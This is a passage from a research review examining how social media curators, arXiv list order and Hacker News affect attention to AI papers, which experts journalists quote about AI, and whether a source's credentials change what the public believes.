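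$$\text{effect} = (Y_1 - N_1) - (Y_0 - N_0).$$

$Y_1$ is the share of promoted papers that are highly cited, and $N_1$ is the share of promoted papers with high review scores. $Y_0$ and $N_0$ are the same shares for the controls.

As an invented example, suppose 60% of promoted papers and 40% of controls are in the top half for citations, and 53% of promoted papers and 47% of controls are in the top half for review scores. The raw gap in citations is 20 percentage points. The formula subtracts the 6-point gap in review scores, which leaves (60 − 53) − (40 − 47) = 14 points.

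Before the correction, promoted papers in the real data were 19 percentage points more likely than controls to be in the top half for citations, 16 points more likely to be in the top quarter and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. The corrected gaps were smaller, but none of their confidence intervals included zero. Weissburg and colleagues conclude that promotion does less for the most highly cited papers, which is true of the gap in percentage points but not of the ratio between the two groups. With equal numbers of promoted papers and controls, a 9-point gap means that about 14.5% of promoted papers and about 5.5% of controls reached the top tenth, a ratio of 2.6. The ratio for the top half is only about 1.5.

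Trust in the correction depends on the review scores, which Weissburg and colleagues could find for both papers in only 939 of 7,222 pairs (13%). They detected no significant difference in scores within those pairs, or in citations between those pairs and the full set. However, the papers in the other 87% of pairs may still differ in ways that reviewers would have noticed.

A more basic problem is that the subtraction works only if the differences between papers that the matching missed change citations and review scores by the same number of points. Suppose the posts had no effect and the curators simply chose more exciting papers. Excitement might add 20 points to the share of highly cited papers but only 6 to the share with high scores, since reviewers also mark exciting papers down for missing experiments. The numbers would then be the same as in the example, and the formula would still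 give the posts an effect of 14 points. Review scores are also noisy, as the conference experiment by Tomkins and colleagues showed, and this noise hides real differences in quality, so the formula subtracts too little.

Another bias could make the estimate too low. The curators often posted a preprint before its reviews were finished, and if some reviewers saw the post and were impressed, the formula subtracts part of the real effect. This seems less serious than the problem with excitement, because spotting exciting papers early is more or less what a curator does.

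### Any tweet at all

In *Effects of Research Paper Promotion via ArXiv and X*, Bagchi, Malmi and Grabowicz (2025) tested whether a paper gained citations if anyone at all had tweeted about it. Their dataset has more than half a million papers, but only 18,113 are in computer science and the rest are in physics. They estimated that promotion on X added 44.4 (± 8) citations to a computer science paper in its first five years, and 6.9 (± 3.5) to a physics paper. The gains were 58% and 29% relative to the average paper in each field. A tweet by an author rather than someone else added another 28 citations in computer science but made no clear difference in physics.

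The researchers used one statistical model to predict a paper's citations and another to predict whether anyone would tweet about it. Both models used traits such as the authors' records, the conference or journal, the subfield and the date. The method gives the right answer if either model is correct, provided that no important trait is missing and that tweeted and untweeted papers overlap enough in these traits to be compared.

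Very few untweeted papers resembled the tweeted ones. Given one of each at random, the second model would have identified the tweeted one about 97% of the time in computer science and about 99% of the time in physics. The choice of control variables probably explains much of this. One of them was the number of followers of the people who tweeted about the paper, which is necessarily zero if nobody did. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the model of citations, which explained only 19% of the variation among computer science papers.

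The "untweeted" papers are also an odd group. Of the computer science papers with data, 13,564 had at least one tweet and 2,929 had none. A paper that nobody mentions over several years is probably obscure for good reasons, and a paper that becomes famous will eventually get a tweet. Bagchi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that most tweets come within a day or so of publication, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

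They also found that the gap widened over the first four years in computer science but not in physics. They take this as a sign that computer scientists follow one another's attention more, a form of cumulative advantage, though better papers could pull ahead in the same way. The estimates cover only papers from 2017 or earlier, before any of the posts in the study of AK and Komatsuzaki. By 2022, 78% of the computer science papers had a tweet, so having one no longer set a paper apart much, and who posted it probably matters more now.

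### Tweeting papers at random

Picking papers at random can avoid most of these problems. Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024) did this in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, and promoted the papers themselves. They were eleven life scientists who were popular on Twitter, with an average of about 15,000 followers each at the start and 20,000 by the end. Each was assigned one journal. Once a month for ten months, a random number generator chose five of the journal's recent papers, and the scientist tweeted about one and not the other four. This produced 110 tweeted papers and 440 controls.

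At the five journals that supplied daily figures, tweeting papers raised their downloads to 3.9 times those of the controls on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times the next day, after which the difference faded. But a typical tweet got only about 3,000 views and 18 clicks through to the paper. Three years later, the tweeted papers had 12% more citations than the controls on Google Scholar and 7% more on Web of Science, a more selective index, but neither difference was statistically significant.

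Times Higher Education's *Social media posts about research 'fail to boost citations'* (2024) reported this trial, so it is not a second study. The headline is a little too strong, because the p-value for Google Scholar implies that the trial is compatible with anything from about a tenth fewer citations to about a third more. Branch and colleagues calculated that they would have needed at least 330 tweeted papers to detect a true difference of 12%, and 770 to detect one of 7%. With four controls for each tweeted paper, 770 becomes 3,850 papers in total, which is the source of the magazine's "almost 4,000". The magazine also seems to have treated two earlier trials as one. One reported a very large gain in citations, and the other offered free access to the tweeted papers.

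Those two trials and four others appear below. The figures for public health, heart disease and headache come from Branch and colleagues' review of earlier experiments, and those for neurosurgery come from *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*.

| Field | Papers | Promotion | Citations of promoted papers and controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | 130 | The journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | 4.11 and 3.65 after two years |
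| Heart disease | 694 | Twitter, plus a day of free access | 12% more for promoted papers |
| Chest surgery | 112 | Tweets from 13 accounts | 3.1 and 0.7 after one year |
| Headache | 48 | Press releases, social media, Wikipedia and more | 11% to 19% more for promoted papers after two years |
| Life sciences | 550 | One tweet by a popular scientist | 13.4 and 12.0 after three years |
| Neurosurgery | 177 | One post by the journal | 5.35 and 7.09 after two years |

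The public health trial is the oldest. Its researchers reported in 2016 that promotion had made no difference, and *If I tweet will you cite later?* (Tonia, Van Oyen and colleagues, 2020) found the same after a longer wait. But the journal had only 403 followers on Twitter and 140 on Facebook when the trial began, so this was a weak test of promotion.

The trials with positive results also have problems. In the heart disease trial, any gain could have come from the free access, and a critic argued that a more suitable analysis would have made the 12% difference non-significant. An outside reanalysis of the chest surgery trial found no benefit, though the trial's researchers stand by their result. The headache trial had only 24 papers in each group, and its promotion involved much more than tweeting. Its gain was significant in two citation databases but not in a third.

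Several trials also measured reading. The Scholarly Kitchen (2019), a blog about academic publishing, describes two at the heart journal *Circulation*. Promotion on social media made no difference to page views over 30 days in the first trial, or in the second, which used more papers and a stronger campaign. The neurosurgery trial found no difference in visits or downloads either. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* reports a trial with 162 articles, in which promotion raised a score for online attention, which counts tweets among other things, but not the number of people who saved the article in a reference manager. So posting about a paper does not always bring it readers, and the popular scientists' tweets seem to have done better than those from most journals' official accounts.

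The largest trial found that promotion clearly increased citations, though the promotion was not on social media. *Citation Advantage of Promoted Articles in a Cross-Publisher Distribution Platform* (Kudlow, Brown and Eysenbach, 2021) describes an experiment with 3,200 articles, half of which a service called TrendMD promoted for six months through links across different publishers. After 12 months, the promoted articles had 50% more citations than the others. At least one of the researchers works for TrendMD, so the result calls for caution, but it makes sense because people who see such links are probably already reading research.

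### Why the results differ

The effect of a post depends a good deal on who sees it. Branch and colleagues note that when a scientist has more than 10,000 Twitter followers, typically about half are members of the public, who rarely write papers. Weissburg and colleagues say that AK and Komatsuzaki have far larger audiences than the accounts in earlier research. People who follow a feed of AI preprints are also more likely to be writing AI papers themselves.

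The Twitter trials also all covered papers in medicine or the life sciences, not AI. AI researchers put their work on arXiv and discuss it on X within hours, often before any journal or conference has accepted it, so a post can reach people while they are still deciding what to build on. In the 162-article trial, the median paper had only one citation after a year, so only a very large effect would have been detectable. Bagchi and colleagues used a five-year window, which gives citations more time to build up but also gives differences in paper quality more time to affect the counts.

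Selection also affects the observational studies, because they compare papers that somebody chose to share with papers that nobody chose, and statistical adjustment only partly removes the difference. But the trials measure what a tweet does for a random paper, not for one a curator would choose. A tweet may do little for a routine paper and a lot for an exciting one that few people would otherwise have found. If so, curators could be good at choosing papers and also help the ones they choose, and a trial with random papers would miss most of that help.

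A post by AK or Komatsuzaki very probably gets a paper more readers and probably some more citations. The ratios of 1.7 and 2.6 are best treated as upper limits on the effect, because they also reflect any skill the curators have at choosing papers. A curator could measure the effect fairly easily by listing the papers worth sharing each week and choosing at random which to post.

### Position in arXiv's daily list

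arXiv itself once ran something close to this experiment by accident. Every weekday it announces new papers in rough order of submission, and a paper that arrives just after the afternoon deadline goes to the top of the next day's list. Haque and Ginsparg (2009), in *Positional Effects on Citation and Readership in arXiv*, studied 23,165 astrophysics papers from 2002 to 2004. (Paul Ginsparg founded arXiv.) A typical list had about 30 papers, and a reader's screen showed only the first two before scrolling. The order lasted one day and left no trace in the archive.

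Papers at the top of the list later received a median of 83% more citations than papers lower down. Many of their authors had aimed for that spot, and submissions spiked in the ten minutes after the deadline. Papers submitted in those ten minutes had a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for papers submitted more than half an hour after the deadline, so authors apparently have a fair idea of which of their papers are good.

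But some papers reached the top without anybody trying, for instance on days when few authors had rushed to submit. Their median citation count was 44% higher than that of papers lower down, so about half of the advantage seems to have come from being seen. A comparison with more papers gives a smaller figure. Among papers that did not arrive early, those in the top three places had a median of 12 citations, a third more than the median of 9 for all papers in places 10 to 40. Papers at number one were also downloaded more, by 82% overall and by 53% for those there by accident.

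This is better evidence than the studies of X, because chance played a large part in where papers were placed and the readers were researchers in the same field. It also shows that one day of extra visibility can matter years later. *Last but not Least* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2010) found that papers near the end of the list gained almost as much in two areas of particle physics, so papers probably benefit from a place that stands out, whether at the top or the bottom.

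The effect may differ in size for AI papers today. Many astronomers read through a list of 30 abstracts over coffee. AI researchers face so many new papers that they may not look at arXiv's list at all, which would make its order matter less and the choices of curators and aggregators matter more.

### Hacker News and Hugging Face

A popular submission to Hacker News brings far more people than an ordinary tweet. *Hacker News submission analysis*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, collects traffic figures that website owners reported after their pages did well there. Most are between about 7,000 and 41,000 views or visitors, hundreds of times the 18 clicks from a tweet in the trial by Branch and colleagues. Owners whose submissions did poorly probably had less reason to publish their numbers.

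For AI, researchers have mostly studied how posts on Hacker News affect the popularity of software on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code and give stars to projects they like. *Launch-Day Diffusion* (Kraishan, 2025) tracked 138 AI projects after they were posted on Hacker News in 2024 or 2025. They gained an average of 121 stars in a day, 189 in two days and 289 in a week. The medians were much lower, because a few very popular projects received many of the stars. Kraishan also reports that projects posted between noon and 6 p.m. Greenwich time gained about 200 more stars than those posted at less favorable hours. That figure is not adjusted for differences between the projects, and in a sample this small and skewed, a couple of very popular projects posted in the afternoon could account for it.

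*Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (Meakpaiboonwattana, Tarntong and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger sample of 1,814 AI projects and found that stars, copies of the code and new contributors all increased after a post. At least 19% of the developers had promoted their own projects. Neither study compared the projects with similar ones that nobody posted. People often post a project soon after it appears, when its makers are likely to be announcing it elsewhere too, so some of the growth would have come without Hacker News. But Kraishan found that star counts were flat before the post and jumped right after it, so the post probably had some effect.

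Hacker News now seems to matter less for papers than for code. In *LLM research on Hacker News is drying up*, Castillo counted submissions by month and found that the share linking to arXiv had fallen quickly in recent months, after an earlier peak around 2019.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, runs a more selective page of daily papers. In *Paper Espresso*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed the 13,388 papers featured there between May 2023 and April 2026, about 2% to 3% of everything on arXiv. The number featured each month rose from 259 to a peak of 923 in October 2025. Being featured does not guarantee much attention, since half of the papers received 13 upvotes or fewer. A tenth received more than 52, and the most popular had 664. Papers that combined topics in unusual ways had about twice the median upvotes of those with conventional combinations.

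Du and colleagues argue that because votes are this uneven, upvotes are a valid way to pick out high-impact work. But visible counts can make popular items more popular whatever their quality, as they did in Music Lab, so uneven votes aren't enough to show this. To find out how much the votes reflect the quality of the papers, someone would have to give randomly chosen papers a few false upvotes at the start, as Chupilkin did with AI agents, or compare the votes with a later measure of quality. Du and colleagues did not measure citations, so their data cannot show whether being featured increases them.

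Early online engagement helps predict citations. *GitScholar* (2026) linked AI papers to the reactions they received on GitHub and found that these improved the precision of citation forecasts by 12 percentage points in the first weeks after publication. The reactions were about as informative as the authors' reputations. They may not cause the citations, however, since programmers may simply recognize useful work early. The finding can therefore help readers identify papers that will matter, but it doesn't show that authors would gain citations by asking friends for GitHub stars.

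One person may also be responsible for a paper appearing on both X and Hugging Face. *Who Powers Open-Source AI Research?* (Wolf and Ríos, 2026) describes AK as the main curator of Hugging Face's daily papers, and AK also shared 65% of the papers that Komatsuzaki posted. A reader who sees the same preprint on Hugging Face and from both AK and Komatsuzaki on X has seen fewer independent recommendations than it seems.

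### Whose papers get picked

Weissburg and colleagues found that papers from the United States dominated both curators' feeds from 2018 to 2021, while the shares from other countries stayed small and fairly steady. Over the same years, China's share of the world's AI preprints rose and the American share slipped slightly. The researchers assigned each paper to the country where most of its authors' institutions were based. Some of the gap is an artefact of this method, which counts someone who works for an American company in London or Beijing as American. Many papers also had no usable affiliation. The researchers do not accuse the curators of bias, and these figures can't show whether the curators preferred American papers or something else that those papers more often had, such as a famous laboratory.

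There is less evidence on institutions. Sergey Levine of Berkeley appeared most often in AK's feed, with 85 papers, followed by Furu Wei and Jianfeng Gao of Microsoft, with 82 and 71. Luke Zettlemoyer of the University of Washington and Meta topped Komatsuzaki's list with 31, followed by Quoc Le and Yi Tay, both known for their work at Google. Large companies and leading universities are clearly prominent, but they also write many papers. No single author dominated AK's feed, since even Levine's 85 papers were less than 1% of what AK shared.

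Wolf and Ríos ranked organizations by how often Hugging Face's daily papers in 2025 referred to their models and datasets, not by who wrote the papers. If a team at Google tested a model made by Alibaba, Alibaba would get the credit. This could explain why their results seem to differ from the other findings, with Google only twentieth and Microsoft outside the top twenty.

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed people who study the safety of language models, and most respondents believed that an author's prominence, institution and location affect how visible a paper is. This is the opinion of a few dozen people, but it fits the advantage that company names had in conference reviews. Four respondents added that a blog post from a major laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic can make a large difference. Unlike most university groups, a laboratory with its own audience can promote its findings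 without waiting for a curator to choose them.

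## Whom journalists quote about AI

News stories bring claims about AI to people who don't read arXiv or follow curator accounts, and reporters choose whose claims those people hear. Companies featured heavily in this coverage well before ChatGPT. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. Nearly 60% of the articles dealt with a company's new product, announcement or initiative. Of the sources cited, 33% came from industry and 17% were academics, and industry sources outnumbered government ones six to one. Elon Musk came up in 12% of the articles.

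### The academics who get into the news

In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), Brennen, Schulz and colleagues looked at which academics make it into the news. They searched Google Scholar for people with a British or American university email address who listed AI, machine learning, deep learning or neural networks as their field. They took the 150 most cited in each country, but excluded one British scholar for lack of reliable data. They then counted how often 34 British and 80 American outlets had mentioned each scholar in connection with AI between September 1980 and September 2019.

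| Group | UK mentions | UK citations | US mentions | US citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most mentioned scholars | 76.9% | 9.1% | 70.0% | 7.9% |
| Ten most cited scholars | 7.5% | 27.4% | 3.6% | 20.2% |
| Scholars with industry ties | 56.6% | 15.0% | 71.9% | 19.3% |
| Scholars with no mentions | 0% | 54.7% | 0% | 52.1% |

Across both countries, the 16% of scholars who worked for a company received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the citations. More than half of the scholars had no mentions.

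The first two rows of the table are easy to mix up. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) mistakenly attributes 70% of the media space to the ten most cited scholars, who had less than 8%.

Brennen and colleagues also fitted a negative binomial regression, a model for counts that vary widely, to predict a scholar's mentions from citations, years since first publication, gender, discipline and industry ties. With the other four factors held equal, scholars with industry ties had 34.6 times as many mentions as other scholars in the UK and 20.6 times as many in the US. These multipliers are very uncertain, with standard errors that imply ranges of roughly 11 to 108 for the UK and 9 to 48 for the US. The plain averages differ by less, about eightfold in the UK and elevenfold in the US, and are easier to defend. Twenty more years since first publication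 were associated with roughly four times as many mentions.

Citations did not significantly predict mentions (p = 0.06 in the UK and 0.25 in the US). This does not show that reporters ignore academic standing, because everyone in the sample was highly cited and the study could not compare eminent researchers with obscure ones. The sample also included some physicists who use AI in their work. Google Scholar credits every member of a physics collaboration with the citations to its papers, which may have thousands of authors, so a particle physicist can have a very high citation count even though few reporters would ask one to comment on chatbots.

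The count also included people who were named but not quoted. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was in the sample because his Google Scholar profile listed a university email address. A story that named him when reporting a DeepMind announcement would therefore count as a mention of an academic. But he seems to be an exception. Of the twelve people with more than 30 mentions each, eleven had worked in university departments (two of them as philosophers), and nine had strong industry ties.

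### Deadlines, copied quotes and press offices

Brennen and colleagues interviewed 17 British technology journalists and five AI researchers to find out why the same few names recur. Reporters on a deadline need someone who will answer quickly and say something usable. Finding a new source takes time, and the new person may be dull. One journalist admitted that reporters tend to stay too long with anyone who "has got a plausible manner and speaks well". Goldman warned novices not to mistake this kind of polish for knowledge. Some tabloid and online reporters also have to meet traffic targets, which encourages them to return to subjects that have drawn readers before.

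Journalists also watch what other outlets publish, and some reuse quotes that another reporter gathered, which a tabloid reporter described as close to stealing. A single interview can therefore put a researcher into several newspapers and make it look as if every newspaper consults them. This is another example of cumulative advantage, and the repeated quotes add no support to what the researcher said.

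Company press offices make journalists' work even easier. One journalist estimated receiving at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Some of the journalists firmly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did it regularly. Many university press offices still cannot match the companies' efforts.

People who write about journalism also copy press releases. The Reuters Institute announced the 2018 study in a release titled *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, which wrongly gave the 33% as a share of articles instead of sources. The European Journalism Observatory then repeated a sentence from the release almost word for word, under the heading "How News About AI Is Really Just Marketing For The Tech Industry".

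### Whether fame comes before the company job

These habits would favour researchers at companies, but Brennen and colleagues accept that news mentions could be leading to industry ties instead. One journalist complained that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind". Large technology companies had been hiring prominent academics for years, and some let them keep a university post.

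This is hard to rule out because they recorded who worked for a company in 2019 but counted mentions back to 1980. If Google hired a professor in 2018 after newspapers had quoted them for ten years, all ten years would count as coverage of an industry scholar. Comparing professors' coverage before and after companies hired them with that of similar professors who stayed at their universities would help separate the two explanations.

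A third possibility is that companies and reporters wanted the same people for the same reason. Companies may have been hiring specialists in deep learning, which reporters were writing about anyway. They were not simply hiring the most cited researchers, since scholars with industry ties had only slightly more than their share of citations. All three explanations are probably partly true, so the eightfold and elevenfold gaps are larger than the effect of a company job on a researcher's publicity.

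### Familiar experts with a new message

Canadian newspapers relied on a few experts in much the same way. In *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) studied coverage from 2012 to 2021 and interviewed journalists. The name of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning in Montreal, appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles, and only a handful of politicians and technology leaders appeared more often. One journalist defended quoting such experts by asking who could be better placed to talk about AI than "the one who is actually making it". But the experts rarely explained how the technology worked, since journalists thought the details too complex for their readers. They mostly talked about what AI would do, a subject on which they had less authority.

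Dandurand and colleagues describe the computer scientists Bengio, Hinton and Joëlle Pineau as advocates of AI with a stake in its success. That soon became a poor description of Bengio and Hinton. In 2023 Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. He and Hinton are also the first two signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, told The Logic, a Canadian news site, that there is "only so much oxygen" for the two to take up.

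Reporters seem to have kept quoting the same experts while the message changed. Because reporters habitually favour particular people, whatever those people currently believe gets attention. A reader who followed the most quoted Canadian experts would have heard mostly optimism in 2019 and a good deal of alarm a few years later. How often Bengio's name appeared would not have helped the reader decide which was right.

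### Company sources and a cautious tone

Researchers disagree about whether AI coverage is too kind to the industry. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who worked on both Reuters Institute studies, concludes in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that industry sources tend to lead the coverage, which often takes their claims at face value. Nielsen cites Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, who reviewed 30 studies and found mostly positive evaluations of AI and a focus on economics. But in *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found a cautious tone in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Grand promises were rare in their sample, and less common than remarks that AI had fallen short of earlier promises.

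The study by Vicsek and colleagues was published after ChatGPT's release but covers 208 articles from before it, dated July 2021 to June 2022. At least one person from a company or business appeared in 155 of the articles (75%), which doesn't contradict the older finding about sources. The tone of the articles varied considerably depending on who else appeared in them.

| People cited in the article | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
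|---|---|---|---|
| Company or business people | 155 | 51% | 30% |
| Researchers and other experts outside companies | 134 | 43% | 34% |
| Politicians and officials | 35 | 14% | 63% |
| Former company employees | 32 | 31% | 56% |
| Activists | 8 | 13% | 88% |

Vicsek and colleagues also recorded whether the people cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion, as a university researcher may have in a system built in their own laboratory. When everyone cited had such a stake, 71% of the articles focused mainly on benefits, compared with 12% when nobody did. This gap doesn't show that the sources set the tone, because the event being covered may determine both who is quoted and how the story reads. For example, journalists quote the company when it launches a product and an activist when there is a scandal.

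Journalists supplied some of the caution themselves. In the *New York Times*, 38% of the articles that cited only people with a stake in AI still emphasized costs, compared with 7% in the *Wall Street Journal*. The share of industry sources in an article therefore does not show whether the article is critical.

The *New York Times* also quoted people from companies heavily after ChatGPT came out. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a sample of its articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 6% came from civil society organizations, according to *Selective Perspectives*, a report on the same study. Barakat also noticed that the newspaper called people in the industry simply "experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

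The difference between this 67% and the 33% from 2018 does not show that the industry's share has doubled, because the earlier figure comes from six British outlets and the later one from a single American newspaper over three months. Barakat's sample also included business and legal news, such as the dismissal of a lawsuit that Musk's company X had brought against a research group, and reporters have to quote the companies in such stories. It would be more worrying if company staff made up two-thirds of the people whom reporters ask to judge what AI can do, but Barakat's figure does not separate those people from the rest.

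The method of counting can change which group ranks first. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) covers eight American, British, German and Swiss newspapers from November 2020 to November 2022. Human coders recorded who put forward each interpretation of AI in 1,588 articles. Journalists accounted for 62.6%, business people for 13.4%, scientists for 11.5% and politicians for 3.2%. With journalists left out, business people supplied about 36% of the interpretations and scientists about 31%, a much narrower gap than Brennen and Nielsen had found. When Zai and colleagues instead used software to pick out names that were the subject of a sentence, politicians came first with 32.8%. People can be in the news without saying anything about AI, which is also a reason for caution about the name counts for British and American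 academics and for Bengio.

Other recent analyses measured only tone or themes. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used language models to label news articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. The abstract describes 12,924 articles as being about AI, but 4,000 of them were a comparison group on other subjects. North American articles about AI drew cautionary lessons more often than those from elsewhere, by 15.1 percentage points. The gap shrank to 5 points after an adjustment for how negative the articles were in general. Within North America, 33% of the articles about AI were negative, compared with 41% of those on other subjects.

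João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied how the *New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil covered AI from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found less hype than critics of the press had assumed, but the newspapers presented AI's arrival as inevitable. Magalhães thinks this served the large technology companies, and that journalists should arguably have given more space to people who have long called for radical resistance to how AI is being developed and introduced.

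The counts and the tone studies suggest that newspapers quote many people from AI companies and that their coverage is fairly cautious. The evidence on quoting is stronger, though the results vary with the measure, and the level of caution depends heavily on the newspaper.

### Sceptics and people warning of catastrophe

No published study seems to have counted how often journalists quote people who doubt that AI will keep improving, or people who warn that it will cause a catastrophe. The closest figures use categories that mix the two. Canadian newspapers mentioned the physicist Stephen Hawking more than any other critic, 71 times, but he feared that AI would become too powerful rather than doubting its progress. The activists in American newspapers were mostly critical of AI, but someone who objects to face recognition may have no view on how fast the technology is advancing. Barakat found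 that the *New York Times* typically presented academics and people from nonprofits as sceptics whatever they had said, so a count based on how articles describe people would also be inaccurate.

Some figures cover the claims in articles rather than the people quoted. Vicsek and colleagues found that 53% of their articles mentioned shortcomings of AI, mostly technical ones. Only five of the 208 mentioned fears of massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. In the study by Zai and colleagues, 16% of the interpretations concerned AI's limits or scientific uncertainty about it. Before ChatGPT, then, large newspapers quite often reported that AI had limits and seldom reported that it might threaten humanity's existence. Warnings of catastrophe have probably become more common since. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, an analysis of established American media,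 lists existential risk among the main fears in that year's coverage, along with disinformation, job losses, bias and environmental costs.

The tone of news coverage is a poor substitute for the missing count of which views on AI progress journalists quote. An article about extinction is negative, but the people it quotes usually expect AI to become extremely capable. An article about a useful new tool for radiologists is positive and may quote someone who thinks progress is slow. Newspapers could become more negative about AI while giving more space to people who expect fast progress, and a study of tone would detect only the change in tone.

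A proper count would record what each quoted person expects AI to be able to do, separately from whether they welcome it, and compare the mix with a survey of researchers. It would also need newer articles, since the dated samples above end in 2024, before METR published its chart. Coverage of Apple's 2025 paper on the limits of reasoning models and of the entrepreneur Matt Shumer's essay on rapid progress shows that both kinds of claim can reach the press, but single episodes aren't enough to tell which kind reporters favour.

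## Whether an expert's name changes what the public believes about AI

A well-known name can get a claim heard without making people believe it. The evidence on curators and reporters is mostly about who gets heard. The experiments on status bias measured judgments, but only those of specialist reviewers. Researchers can test whether a speaker's standing changes what the public believes about AI by giving randomly chosen people the same text and varying only its source.

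The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* shows why attention and belief need to be assessed separately. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, call it the most successful effort so far to draw public and media attention to the risk of extinction. Yet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low afterwards, and the share of poll respondents who worried about losing control of AI stayed at around 60%. But searches measure curiosity better than belief, and nobody knows what the share would have been without the statement.

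### The same figures from a scientist and from the news

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. One group read nothing. Two read that AI could greatly reduce energy use in buildings, and two read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. In each pair, one text credited its figures to scientific work and the other credited the same figures to a news article. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The group that read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5, and the other groups' averages differed from it.

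| Text | Crediting a scientific source | Crediting a news article |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to AI | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Unfavourable to AI | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the texts changed participants' beliefs a good deal, but the source made almost no difference. This is surprising because participants had said beforehand that they trusted scientists far more than the news media (in the group that read nothing, about 74 out of 100 compared with 47). Given the standard errors, the source could still have had a modest effect, with a true gap between the two favourable texts of up to about 7 points in either direction.

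Of the 14 outcomes that Brodeur and colleagues measured, the source mattered for only one. The favourable text did more to make people want an AI-enabled fridge when it credited scientists. With 14 outcomes and two texts, one or two such results would be likely by chance. The unfavourable text raised support for regulating AI companies by a statistically significant 7.6 points when it credited a scientist, and by a non-significant 3.3 points when it credited the news. The 4.3-point difference could easily be chance, so it does not show that the scientist was more persuasive.

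The experiment compared rather similar sources. One version cited a scientist without giving a name, post or prize, and many readers of the other version probably assumed that the newspaper had got its figures from scientists. So the result suggests that "a scientist says" adds little to a text that already contains specific figures, though a Nobel laureate's name might still add something.

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans that also found no effect of labels. The messages shifted people's views of public policies by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the writer, according to *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026). Most participants believed the labels, so people ignoring or doubting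 them can't explain the result. But the messages were about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes, not about AI.

### Labels on weak arguments

Source labels have had large effects in other experiments. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalization. Each participant saw one of four labels on every comment (human, AI, human with AI assistance, or AI with human assistance) or no label.

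Sound comments scored about 3.8 out of 5 whatever the label. Fallacious comments scored 3.35 when labeled as human-written, but 2.53 when labeled as AI-written and 2.40 with no label. People who saw "human" or "human with AI assistance" also finished about three minutes sooner, which Nahar and colleagues take as a sign that the labels encouraged them to think less. Having no label worked much like the AI label, which is odd because most people would presumably assume that a person had written a comment on a news site. None of the labels mentioned expertise, so the study shows that information about a source can affect how people judge an argument, but it doesn't show what effect a credential has.

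In an earlier experiment that did use a credential, Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues (2022) showed 10,195 people in 24 countries meaningless statements about the cosmos, faith and empathy. They attributed each statement to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. People generally found the statements more credible when they were attributed to the physicist. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) uses this design to test language models, and adds equally meaningless statements containing physics terms such as "entropy" and "decoherence".

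Differences between the texts in these experiments probably explain some of the disagreement. Readers can think about the fact in the statement about AI and Ireland, but they can judge a meaningless sentence only by its speaker. Labels also made no difference to the sound comments. A bare timeline claim, such as that AI will do most office jobs by 2030, resembles the physicist's statement because few readers can assess it for themselves. Names may therefore matter more for forecasts than they did for electricity use, though no one has shown this.

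The experiments also measured different things. Brodeur and colleagues and Gallegos and colleagues asked people what they believed about the subject, while the others asked them to rate the text or its author. People may rate a text highly because they respect its author, without changing their beliefs. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, cites a study in which people rated an argument as less persuasive when its label attributed it to an "AI expert" instead of a human expert. That rating doesn't show that the argument changed fewer minds.

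### Experts who criticise AI on social media

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise and emotion*, more closely reproduced how people see claims about AI online. They showed 102 people at Chinese universities mock posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, all negative about AI. Half appeared under the profiles of people raters had judged to be experts, and half under those of popular users with little expertise. After each post, participants rated how useful and how easy to use they thought AI was.

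People had a slightly better opinion of AI after criticism from experts than after criticism from other people. They rated its usefulness at 4.77 out of 7 after experts' posts and 4.58 after other people's. For ease of use the averages were 3.91 and 3.83, a difference that was significant in only one of the paper's two tests. Liu and colleagues suggest that people distrust experts and react against what they say.

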